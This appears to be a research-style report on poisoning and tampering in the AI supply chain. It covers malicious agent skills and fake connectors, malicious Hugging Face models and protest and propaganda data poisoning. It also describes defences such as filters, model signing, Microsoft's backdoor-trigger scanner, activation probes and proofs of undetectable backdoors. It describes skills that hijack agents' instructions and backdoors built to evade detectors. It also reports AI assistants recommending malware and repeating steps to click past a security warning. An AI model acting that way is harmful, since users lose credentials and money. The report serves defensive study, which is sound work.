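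Most of the ClawHavoc skills had a professional-looking page that said the user had to install another program before the skill would work. That program was malware that stole passwords, API keys and cryptocurrency. The user could install it, or an agent with permission to run commands could do so for them. The attackers chose subjects with wide appeal or wealthy users. Koi counted 111 skills for cryptocurrency users, 57 for YouTube and 29 with names that resembled ClawHub's own.

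A few skills were better disguised. Two had hundreds of lines of working code for searching a betting market, with one line in the middle of each that gave the attacker control of the computer. Another posed as a weather tool but sent the attacker the agent's private settings file, where users store secret keys.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub and concluded that most were familiar software attacks in a new setting, but some depended on the agent. One skill used the agent to stay active on the computer, and others rewrote its standing instructions to give it a new identity and new goals.

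ClawHub responded to the February reports by adding automatic screening, and it removed many of the malicious skills. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills in a snapshot of the site from 20 April. By 15 July, only 23 of them still had an identifiable entry, and all 23 were labelled malicious or suspicious. But Unit 42 examined skills from February to May and found five malicious ones that ClawHub had not blocked. Three delivered malware, including one that reused a server from the first wave more than three months after its exposure.

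The other two skills used no malware. One posed as an adviser on foreign banks and brokers. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and recommend them through links that could earn the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, even long after the user had installed the skill. The other skill directed agents to pay cryptocurrency into its operator's wallet as part of a scheme to launch a new token. The operator bought in first at the lowest price and could sell once the agents' activity had made the token look popular.

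Skills like these are hard to screen. A scanner that looks for harmful programs finds none, and a rule against commission links would also catch honest businesses. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 ClawHub skills and found that the scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38 percent).

### FakeGit

FakeGit, a campaign on the code-sharing site GitHub, is much larger than ClawHavoc. *AgentBaiting* (2026), by Island, a company that sells a secure browser to businesses, counted about 7,600 malicious repositories created by about 6,600 accounts. Only about 1,400 of the repositories had an AI theme, and over 800 of those posed as skills or connectors. The AI-themed wave peaked in April 2026.

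The attackers copied real projects and sometimes impersonated their developers. One account name differed from an established developer's by a single character, and the profiles were nearly identical. Each page had ordinary-looking instructions to download an archive and run its contents. One supposed connector was advertised as having 263 tools for a business database, but its archive contained only a program disguised as a text file and two files to launch it. This program, SmartLoader, installed StealC, which steals passwords and active login sessions. The attackers used the promised access to company data as bait, and the malware took over the user's computer directly.

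Island measured more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the repositories. That figure doesn't measure how many computers the attackers infected. People can download a file without running it, software can download the same file many times, and attackers can inflate the counts, as the fake Privacy Filter showed. Thousands of the other repositories stored their archives in a way that leaves no public download count, so the total number of downloads could be higher.

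More than 600 listings for the fake skills and connectors appeared on other websites that catalogue agent add-ons. Some of these sites reproduced the attackers' instructions, including the download link. Island couldn't tell whether the attackers had submitted the listings or the sites had copied them automatically. Either way, the add-ons would have looked more legitimate to a user who checked a second site.

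AI assistants also directed people to the malware. When Island asked Gemini for a free connector to Walmart, Gemini's first recommendation was a FakeGit repository. ChatGPT listed the same repository among three options and called it the best place to start. When asked for a skill that writes cinematic prompts, Claude Code recommended a harmless one but offered a malicious one as an alternative. It then repeated the attackers' installation steps, which included clicking past a security warning. In other runs, Claude Code noticed the suspicious contents and refused to recommend them.

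Island published only a few examples and no success rate, so its examples don't show how often this happens. The requests were very specific, and a search for something obscure may return few legitimate results. The same weakness may lead chatbots to cite propaganda sites. Still, the assistants sent users to malware without poisoned training data or a planted backdoor, because they relied on what they found in web searches.

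Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that the security company Bitsight found members of underground criminal forums studying how the FakeGit campaign worked, including how its fake connectors got into public registries.

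## How common poisoning and tampering are outside the laboratory

Criminals were behind FakeGit and the malicious skills on ClawHub, but researchers built nearly every known backdoor in a language model. It helps to judge how real each threat is by how far it has got. Researchers may have shown only that an attack works in an experiment, or somebody may have attempted it in public. Investigators may have found the results in a real system, including a platform where people download models. In the most serious cases, there is evidence that the attack harmed someone.

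| Case | How far it has got | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors planted through pretraining text | Shown in experiments | A known attempt on a commercial model |
| Backdoors in altered weights | Shown in experiments, including a few public demonstrations | A known criminal or state attack |
| Poison Fountain, a protest campaign | Attempted in public | Evidence that a developer trained on its data |
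| The Pravda network | Attempted in public, with pages found in an archive used for training | Evidence that it changed any model's weights |
| False web pages repeated in AI search answers | Found in real systems | Any sign that the weights changed |
| Malicious code in model files and add-ons | Found on real platforms | A reliable count of victims |
| Interference with training by a ByteDance intern | Found in a real system, by the company's own account | Any sign of a backdoor |

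People who ran the malicious files or add-ons very probably lost passwords or money, but investigators have much better counts of the files and downloads than of the victims. The intern's interference may have harmed ByteDance, but there is no known harm to its customers.

### Malicious models on Hugging Face

Published counts of dangerous models on Hugging Face range from dozens to tens of thousands, mostly because they count different things. A scanner typically marks a file "unsafe" if it uses a function that attackers could misuse. It may mark a model "suspicious" for having a feature that can hold code, such as a Lambda layer, which lets a developer put a small Python program inside a model. To confirm that a model with either label is malicious, somebody has to extract the code and work out what it does. Scanners also disagree. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, a guide to the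 security company's scanner, warns that Hugging Face may label a model "Dangerous" when JFrog's scanner does not find it malicious, and vice versa.

The most careful count is in *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers ran a scanner for three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The scanner followed data through suspicious code, so it could recognise a program that collected information about a computer and sent it to a stranger. The researchers then reviewed the code by hand and counted 91 malicious models among 705,991, or about one in 7,800.

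Some of the 91 were apparently harmless demonstrations by other researchers, but intent was not always clear. One account had uploaded ten models labelled "for research use", yet they opened connections that gave servers in countries including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland remote control of the user's computer. The team also found nine malicious scripts among 176,386 datasets. One of them stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser, so it is unlikely to have been research.

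Cruder counts are much higher because they include harmless function calls. In the same scan, Python's getattr function, which looks up part of a program by name, accounted for 91 percent of the calls the scanner flagged as risky. Hugging Face labelled getattr "unsafe", but Zhao and colleagues found no malicious use of it.

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* appears to give the latest overall total from a Hugging Face scanning partner. By 1 April 2025, the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. The company treats any ability to run unexpected code as unsafe, whatever the intent, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. This rule is sensible for deciding what to block, but it makes the total a poor count of attacks. In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found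 3,354 that could run code when someone loaded or used them. Hugging Face's own scanner had not marked 1,347 of those as unsafe.

| Scan | What it counted | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, early scan | Models able to run code | 3,354 | More than 400,000 models | About 0.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Malicious models | 91 | 705,991 models | 0.013% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Malicious dataset scripts | 9 | 176,386 datasets | 0.005% |
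| Protect AI, April 2025 | Models with an "unsafe" or "suspicious" issue | 51,700 | 1.41 million repositories | 3.7% |

JFrog (2025) examined the models that Hugging Face marked "unsafe" because of their pickle files, and concluded that more than 96 percent were false alarms. More than 28,000 models carried the "suspicious" label, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. JFrog was promoting its own scanner as more accurate, but its finding fits the getattr result. JFrog's percentage applies only to pickle files marked "unsafe", so it can't be used to estimate how many of Protect AI's 51,700 models were malicious.

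Counts can also be too low. JFrog found a model marked safe that fetched a second, malicious model when loaded. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* summarises an earlier JFrog scan that flagged around 100 worrying models, about a fifth of which could give an attacker remote access. The total is close to the 91 that Zhao and colleagues found, although here too other security researchers may have uploaded some of the models.

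One in 7,800 is therefore a reasonable estimate for mid-2024, and nobody seems to have published an equally careful one since. It is far lower than the roughly 12 percent of skills on ClawHub that Koi found to be malicious. For most people, the risk per download is probably lower than one in 7,800 because they download well-known models, unless attackers push a fake to the top of the rankings, as they did with the Privacy Filter copy. Because these scans look mainly for code, the results are almost no help in estimating how many models have backdoors in their weights.

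### Poison as protest

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links to poisoned data in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to find. The data consist of computer code with logic errors and other bugs, according to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). On its website, the group says it wants to damage machine intelligence, which it calls a threat to the human species. A member told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies.

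It is unknown how many websites joined or whether any developer trained on the data. There are good reasons to doubt that the project has had much effect. The buggy code isn't tied to a trigger, so correct programs elsewhere in the training data directly counteract it. Its effect therefore probably depends on its share of the data, and the web already contains a great deal of faulty code. The project also has to advertise its links to recruit websites, which lets AI companies collect samples and filter out anything similar.

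A wider protest movement has formed around the same idea. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that r/poison, a Reddit group created in January, had 46,000 followers by August, though followers do not necessarily post poison. Such groups write false stories in the first person, a style they expect AI companies to value. They once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. Like the BBC reporter's hot dog ranking, this was very likely search poisoning.

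TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warned of a "huge risk of collateral damage". Even if no developer trains on the false stories, people who read them on Reddit may believe them.

### The Pravda network

The pro-Kremlin Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an American Sunlight Project figure reported by Axios. Findings on whether these articles changed what chatbots say depend a great deal on how researchers test the chatbots.

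NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33 percent of answers. It tested ten chatbots with 15 false stories, according to heise online's *Poisoning training data*. A month later, the audit in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers linked to Pravda sites, but only four of them used the link to support a falsehood.

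The audit criticised NewsGuard for choosing obscure questions, publishing too little about its method and failing to separate answers that endorsed a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation. The audit's own sample was small and entirely in English, and five of its prompts came from NewsGuard. The 33 and 5 percent figures both come from questions about known falsehoods, so neither measures how often ordinary users see Russian propaganda.

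The two figures also don't show what the models learned in training. The audit treated the near absence of Pravda links in replies to broad questions as evidence against successful poisoning. That is good evidence about which pages the chatbots' search engines found, but a model that had learned a claim in training could repeat it without linking to anything. A better test would compare models trained before and after the network expanded, with web search turned off.

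DFRLab found that Common Crawl held 37 English-language pages from the Pravda network in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so the network's English pages make up at most about 0.002 percent of one crawl. Comparing the 40,000 pages with the 250 documents that were enough for a gibberish backdoor is misleading, because those documents all trained a model to give one response to one trigger, while the network's articles cover many subjects and have no trigger.

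DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from the Pravda pages. It used Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta whose training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of its content. The researchers instead gave the model the openings of older articles and checked whether it continued with the rest.

The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The researchers couldn't get the model to reproduce text from Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one Doppelgänger site. Common Crawl had saved only empty pages from many sites run by Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media content, because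 its crawler doesn't run the scripts that display the sites' text.

Models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so Meta could have trained on Doppelgänger's pages without the model being able to recite them. Even if a model can recite the RT article, its answers to users' questions may still describe the article's claims as false. DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" is fair for the RT article, if any false propaganda in the data counts as compromise, but the test could not support that statement for the Pravda network.

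Ordinary state media is a far larger source of propaganda in training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training models. State media made up a large share of the text in some languages with little else online, reaching 17.8 percent for Uyghur. A government can influence models in such languages just by openly publishing more than anyone else.

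Developers can also exclude such material from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. They knew of no other developers who had previously filtered out Russian propaganda in this way.

### Paid placement

Some paid publicity has demonstrably reached a model's weights. In the same tests, DFRLab got Llama to reproduce a press release in which China Global Television Network, a state broadcaster, promoted its documentary about the Iraq War. The model could also supply the phone numbers and web addresses of companies named in announcements from PR firms linked to Glassbridge when given the companies' names. Unlike many other Glassbridge pages, the announcements could be read without running a script. This is weak evidence of deliberate poisoning, because the customers may have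 wanted publicity without thinking about AI, but it does show that a paid announcement can get through a large developer's filters.

Marketers now also try to get brands mentioned in chatbot answers, a practice they call generative engine optimisation, or GEO. Karin Du Chenne of the market research company Kantar told AdNews that Reddit has an above-average influence on GEO because it is a community where people share their views. Most of this work probably relies on search, as the hot dog ranking did. Microsoft found 31 companies planting favourable instructions in assistants' memories. Neither method changes a model's weights, and it is much less clear whether anyone has bought content specifically to do that.

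### No confirmed backdoor in a commercial model

Nobody has publicly confirmed a deliberately planted backdoor in a commercial language model that customers were using. Semgrep found no publicly confirmed case in widely used downloadable models either.

Experts disagree about whether tampering with a leading developer's model is practical. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, and some argue that attackers could give more capable models aims that are harder to detect. Others expect security measures to keep attackers away from the training process. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors, calls the poisoning of web-scale datasets "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical". This judgement is based largely on the work of Carlini and colleagues, and concerns what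 attackers could do rather than any known attack.

### Is the threat growing?

Claims that poisoning is growing often fail to distinguish between research, attempts, exposure and harm. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) refers to "the rise of data poisoning attacks" and then cites the 250-document experiment. That experiment measured how few poisoned documents an attack needs, so it does not show how often attacks happen.

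Research has grown and now covers more dangerous payloads. Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data looked at what chatbots wrote, while Hu and colleagues tested whether an agent would run an attacker's command. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), an overview by the government institute AISI Japan, says attacks specific to AI are "increasingly reported", but it draws on academic papers, so the increase partly reflects the growth in research.

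The data on attempts are patchy. Zhao and colleagues found that the number of malicious uploads fluctuated but generally rose between March 2022 and June 2024. However, Hugging Face was also growing, and older malicious models may have disappeared before the scan. Protect AI's two scans could suggest that the dangerous share rose from 0.8 to 3.7 percent, but the company added new kinds of detection between them. Protest poisoning gained followers in 2026.

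The clearest measurement of exposure, the chance that poison or malware reaches a system, is the rise from 37 to about 40,000 Pravda pages. Graf and colleagues estimated a 0.13 percent chance for a planted comment, but there is no earlier figure to compare it with. There is no series of figures for harm.

Company surveys could fill some of these gaps, but only if their questions were precise. A manager who reports "data poisoning" might mean a bad spreadsheet, a prompt injection or a planted backdoor. A useful survey would ask what changed, how the company found out and whether it had retrained the model. It would also include a description of how the companies were chosen.

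### What silence can prove

A successful backdoor could easily go unnoticed even after it is triggered, because a security flaw that it puts into code looks like an ordinary mistake. Even a developer that notices odd behaviour may be unable to trace it to particular documents, and may prefer not to publish what it finds. But attackers also have reason not to poison training data, since malware in a model file can steal passwords the same day, while poisoned web text may never reach a model.

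How much the lack of known cases should reassure anyone depends on how likely a real case would be to come to light. Let $p$ be the probability, before considering the silence, that a backdoor exists, and $d$ the chance that the public would have heard of it by now. After hearing nothing, the probability becomes

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose $p$ is 20 percent, a number chosen only for illustration. If the public would hear of nine in ten backdoors, the absence of reports lowers the probability to about 2 percent. If it would hear of only one in ten, the probability falls only to about 18 percent. Backdoors in weights are probably closer to the second case. Malicious code in popular model files is closer to the first, because many people scan those files and a specialist can read the code.

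## Defences for training data and models

Nobody knows how many backdoors exist, so developers have to defend against them before any attack is confirmed. They can apply defences to the training data, the files they download, the finished model and what they let the model do.

### Recording where data came from

A developer can record where each document came from and when a crawler collected it. The developer can then prefer sources that strangers can't easily write to. Hu and colleagues suggest giving anonymous web text less weight for this reason. If a source later turns out to be bad, the developer can also use the record to find everything that came from it. The record can't show whether a document is poisoned.

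Graf and colleagues propose separating readers' comments from the rest of a web page, so that developers can drop them or filter them more strictly. Developers could also compare successive copies of a page and treat new comments with suspicion. Dropping all comments would stop poisoning through comments, but would also lose useful text, such as answers to technical questions. Stricter default settings in website software would make mass commenting harder. WordPress runs 85.2 percent of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found, and its default settings let them post anonymously on their own test sites.

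The origin of data is hard to judge across the web as a whole. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editor who would notice a malicious change. They consider trusting material only if it appears on many different websites. That would stop an attacker with one site, but the owner of a large network such as Pravda might still get material accepted.

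### Checksums and delayed copies

A checksum is a short code computed from a file. With a good method, changing a single pixel of an image gives a completely different code, and nobody knows how to make another file with the same code. If a dataset's maintainer publishes the checksums, anyone who downloads the data can reject files that have changed, such as images swapped by the buyer of an expired domain. Carlini and colleagues added this check as an option to the program that made 75 percent of the requests to the domains they had bought.

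A file that was already poisoned when the maintainer computed its checksum will always pass the check. The check also rejects images that websites have only resized or re-encoded. A looser kind of checksum tolerates these edits, but an attacker can design an image to fool it.

Wikipedia needs a different defence because its articles are supposed to change. Its editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker couldn't time an edit to the minute, and Carlini and colleagues calculate that this would protect about 90 percent of articles. Wikipedia could also hold each copy for a day and apply corrections that trusted editors made during that time. On the English site, lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits undone from 50 to 90 percent. Both measures are less effective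 for articles with little activity and for languages with few editors.

### Removing duplicates

Developers remove repeated documents mainly to save computing power and to keep models from memorising them. This also stops an attacker from increasing a poisoned text's effect by posting it thousands of times.

Removing duplicate documents does little against varied text. Graf and colleagues added a filter for duplicates, but it did not change how many planted comments survived, probably because each comment was part of a different page. Hu and colleagues had an AI model write their declarations on 10,000 topics in 50 styles, which allows 500,000 combinations, so an attacker with access to a similar model does not need to repeat a document.

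### What a filter can and cannot do

Suppose a developer has a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned. That number was enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The developer's filter catches 99 percent of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of clean ones:

$$250 \times 0.01 = 2.5 \qquad\qquad 1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

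If a filter leaves two or three poisoned documents in the training data and removes a million clean ones, the attack would almost certainly fail, since even 100 poisoned documents were too few in the experiments. Losing a thousandth of the data would do little harm, unless the filter's mistakes fell mostly on one dialect or subject. But only about one flagged document in 4,000 would be poisoned, so people checking the discarded text would struggle to notice the attack.

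The attacker must plant 25,000 documents to get 250 past this filter. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, that means trying about 19 million web pages instead of the 190,000 needed without the filter.

This calculation assumes that the filter has the same 99 percent chance of catching each document, independently of the others. One attacker's documents may well resemble each other, so a filter that misses one could miss all 250. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can't test documents against the filter before posting them, but attackers can do this when developers publish their filters. Finally, it assumes that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 for their main agent backdoor, of which the filter would leave 5,000. In their runs with 2,500 and 50,000 documents, the model produced the attacker's command for only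 about 1 percent of requests, so filtering could badly weaken such a backdoor without removing it.

Filters vary widely in how much poisoned data they catch. *TraceGuard* (2026) tested a filter on 19 poisoned multimodal datasets, which combine types of data such as images and text. The filter caught 98.4 percent of the poison on average and never less than 90 percent, but wrongly flagged 5.4 percent of clean examples. On the same datasets, three other filters caught 46.9, 36.5 and 7.4 percent.

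*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that removes text with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. The filter worked badly because the poisoned text had lower perplexity than the clean text. It caught 2.8 percent of the poison in one dataset and none in two others, while wrongly flagging up to 5 percent of clean examples. Removing the text with the lowest perplexity would have worked better on those two datasets, but a developer would have to know in advance to do this and might lose a lot of well-written text.

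The table applies these rates to the billion documents in the example, though the researchers measured them on much smaller datasets of other kinds.

| Filter | Poison caught | Clean text flagged | Poisoned documents left | Clean documents lost | Documents needed to get 250 through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 99% | 0.1% | 2 or 3 | 1 million | 25,000 |
| *TraceGuard*, average | 98.4% | 5.4% | 4 | 54 million | About 15,600 |
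| Perplexity filter, best of three results | 2.8% | Up to 5% | 243 | Up to 50 million | About 257 |

Filtering is more practical for fine-tuning, because the datasets are smaller. *GradSentry* (2026) examines how each example would change the model's weights, and caught every poisoned example in its own tests. Complete removal is a sensible aim, since even a few missed examples may preserve a backdoor. But computing these changes for every document takes a large fraction of the computation needed for training, so filtering a billion documents this way would require a lot of computing power. The tests also don't show how well the method would work against an attacker who had studied it.

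### Filters that judge form

Most filters in use today were designed to remove spam, broken pages and text in the wrong language, not poison. In tests by Graf and colleagues, such filters removed 94.5 percent of the pages with planted comments that had survived text extraction, and 92.8 percent of the pages with natural comments. They rejected comment pages in general and barely distinguished planted comments from natural ones.

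Zhang and colleagues, who planted several kinds of behaviour during pretraining, expected false claims and product preferences to pass most filters because they look like ordinary text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with material from Poison Fountain, the protest campaign that feeds faulty code to crawlers. Fabricated facts, misused functions or broken logic appeared in 66.5 percent of the campaign's code samples, yet 93.6 percent of the code passed a public set of filters for training data, compared with 95.0 percent of ordinary code from GitHub. The filters check whether code is well formed but not whether it is correct. Running the code would reveal some of the errors but would take far longer.

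The team also tested text from crawler tarpits, programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Filters let through only 16.4 percent of it, but a trivial change in formatting raised that to 91.9 percent. Some protest material has already reached real datasets. *Anti-AI in the Wild* traced 564 documents in Common Crawl to three addresses that people had shared on Reddit, and found one tarpit page that had got through the filters into FineWeb, a public training dataset. One page is very unlikely to affect a model.

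### Scanning, signing and listing model files

A firm that installs somebody else's model usually can't inspect the training data, but it can check the model's files. Formats such as safetensors keep programs out of the weights file, and malware scanners look for harmful code in the rest of the download. Microsoft calls scanning and ordinary software security the first line of defence, and offers malware scanning for prominent models in its own catalogue. JFrog found that scanners raise many false alarms, and they also missed malware in the damaged files on Hugging Face. They aren't designed to find backdoors in the weights.

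To sign a model digitally, the publisher computes a checksum for every file and signs the list with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the list and that the files haven't changed since. This would expose a copy that someone altered on a hosting site. It would also expose a model uploaded by an attacker who took over an organisation's abandoned account name, because the attacker wouldn't have the organisation's key.

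A signature proves who published a model but doesn't prove that the model is harmless. An attacker can sign a backdoored model with their own key. If an intruder alters the weights before the publisher signs them, the altered copy will carry the publisher's valid signature. Users also have to check the signature and know whose to expect. The fake Privacy Filter page included instructions to run a script, and visitors willing to follow them would probably not have looked for OpenAI's signature. The Open Source Security Foundation, a software industry group, released a free tool for signing models in 2025.

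A bill of materials is an inventory of a product's components. For an AI product, it should name the exact version of the model, the model it descends from, any add-ons, the fine-tuning data and the software libraries, with checksums where possible. If somebody reports that a popular model has a backdoor, a firm can use the inventory to find which of its products use a descendant of that model, but the inventory cannot detect backdoors by itself. Keeping it accurate takes continuous work, and it can be incomplete because it depends on what suppliers disclose. Many developers say little about their pretraining data.

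### How Microsoft's scanner searches for a trigger

If the files check out, the weights may still contain a backdoor. Trying every possible trigger is hopeless, because a language model's vocabulary often has more than 32,000 tokens and a trigger may be several tokens long. In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that greatly narrows the search. *The Trigger in the Haystack* describes how it works:

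1. **Get the model to reveal training text.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then makes up a message, often from memory, and backdoored models tend to reproduce their poisoned examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that vary how the model chooses its words.
2. **Look for repeated strings.** Software groups similar outputs and extracts the pieces of text that keep recurring. If the poisoned examples have leaked, the trigger should be among them.
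3. **Score each candidate.** The scanner puts each string before a few simple questions and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Try the best ten.** The scanner adds each to 24 other questions and checks whether the model's answers change sharply.

The score in the third step combines three measurements:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

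Here $x$ is the candidate, $P$ is the set of questions, and the Greek letters weight the measurements. A low total suggests a trigger. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the question. In backdoored models this is unusually low, as if the model handled the trigger separately. $L_{\text{ent}}$ mainly measures how uncertain the model is about what to write next. A normal request for a poem has many possible answers, but a trigger tied to one fixed reply leaves almost no uncertainty. $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model is to still give its usual answer, which a trigger makes much less likely.

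The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to something close to it. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the trigger could also set off the backdoors it tested.

Microsoft tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed hostile phrase, and the scanner detected 36 (88 percent). The trigger made the other six write insecure code, and the scanner detected five of them. In one of those five, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

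Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean models would still flag none of the thirteen about one time in 18. The false-alarm rate matters on a site with more than a million models. If one model in 10,000 had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 1 percent of clean ones, it would raise more than 100 false alarms for each backdoor it found.

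### Backdoors the scanner may miss

The scanner needs the model's weights, so a customer who uses a model through an API can't run it. It works best on backdoors with a fixed trigger and a fixed reply, and Microsoft hasn't tested it on models that process images. Microsoft also warns that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to its exact trigger, and recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

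Other researchers have questioned the assumption that backdoored models leak their poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output wouldn't have triggered it. *TARE* (2026) drew 300,000 samples from a model whose backdoor always worked, and found none of the 1,000 planted strings it searched for.

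Neither test ran the whole scanner, and *TARE* started its samples from random text instead of the marker that Microsoft uses. Both still show that a working backdoor needn't leak under simple sampling. Backdoors made by editing weights directly are probably even harder to detect this way. The Lazarus method changes a few neurons by calculation, so the model may never have trained on any poisoned text that it could leak.

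### Reading the model's internal activity

Another approach watches for the moment when a backdoor takes effect. While a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, $h$, called its activations. A linear probe turns that list into a single score:

$$s = w \cdot h, \qquad w = \bar{h}_{\text{bad}} - \bar{h}_{\text{good}}$$

To find $w$, researchers record the activations for two contrasting sets of text, one good and one bad, and subtract the good set's average from the bad set's. A high score means that the current activity resembles the bad set more. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic tested this on sleeper agents, using general contrasts that didn't contain the trigger, such as a model saying that it was or wasn't doing something dangerous. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probes reached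 an AUROC above 99 percent. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing.

A probe takes very little computation, but the model's operator has to keep it running all the time. The researchers had made the sleeper agents themselves, so the result may not carry over to other models or to a backdoor that an attacker trained to evade a known probe.

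Detecting a trigger also doesn't reveal how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many simpler features, to study backdoors that switched the output language. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, yet turning them off rarely stopped the behaviour, while changing features in another part of the network could stop it.

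Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to the situation that triggers it, such as a particular year. Their methods succeeded on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. In its hypothetical example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells customers advice on which small details of an application to change, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

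One version of the backdoor works in any classifier and relies on digital signatures, the same technique that protects signed model files. The altered model checks whether the details of an application contain a valid signature, and gives the answer the company wants if they do. Only someone with the secret key can create a valid signature. A bank that can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to find even one application that the altered and original models treat differently. An expert who could read the weights might still notice the checking mechanism.

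Even that expert should be unable to detect the other version. The company uses the agreed training method and data, but secretly chooses some of the random numbers that training starts from. To tell the resulting weights from honestly trained ones, the expert would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any realistic computer.

This stronger proof depends on that belief and on the attacker controlling the random numbers. It covers only two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer, and doesn't extend to large language models, which are far more complicated. In 2024, however, Andis Draguns and others built cryptographic checks into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They made the narrower claim that nobody without the key could set off the backdoor, even with full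 access to the weights.

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison data can't achieve this kind of secrecy. The proof covers attackers who teach the model a rule for recognising triggers only through the labels on training examples. If those examples can teach the rule to the attacker's model, an equal number of similar examples can teach it to a defender's model.

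Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86 to 94 percent accuracy and the defender's with 85 to 93 percent. When the rule was designed to be hard to learn, neither did better than chance.

The proof assumes the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, and getting those is usually the hard part. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing search tool to find likely triggers from the model's weights. The resulting examples were good enough when a trigger combined up to eight strings, but often not when it combined ten. The tool was also given the output that the trigger would produce, which a real defender may not know. The two proofs don't conflict, because poisoned data leaves a rule that a defender could in principle recover, while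 someone who controls the weights or the training process may be able to hide one permanently.

### What retraining removes

A developer that can't find a backdoor may still try to remove it by training the model further on clean examples. This works best when the examples contradict the planted behaviour, as the German backdoor planted by Souly and colleagues showed, but a developer that doesn't know the behaviour can't choose such examples. Ordinary post-training did nothing to stop the strongest agent backdoor planted by Hu and colleagues.

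General preferences seem easier to remove, at least in larger models. Graf and colleagues used comments to make models favour one company, and some of these comments didn't label the question and answer. In their largest model, the unlabelled comments raised preference for the company by 18.2 percentage points after pretraining, but no effect remained after clean fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues' plain-prose declarations survived very well, so ordinary prose alone doesn't determine whether poison lasts. The trigger may explain the difference, because clean examples rarely contain one.

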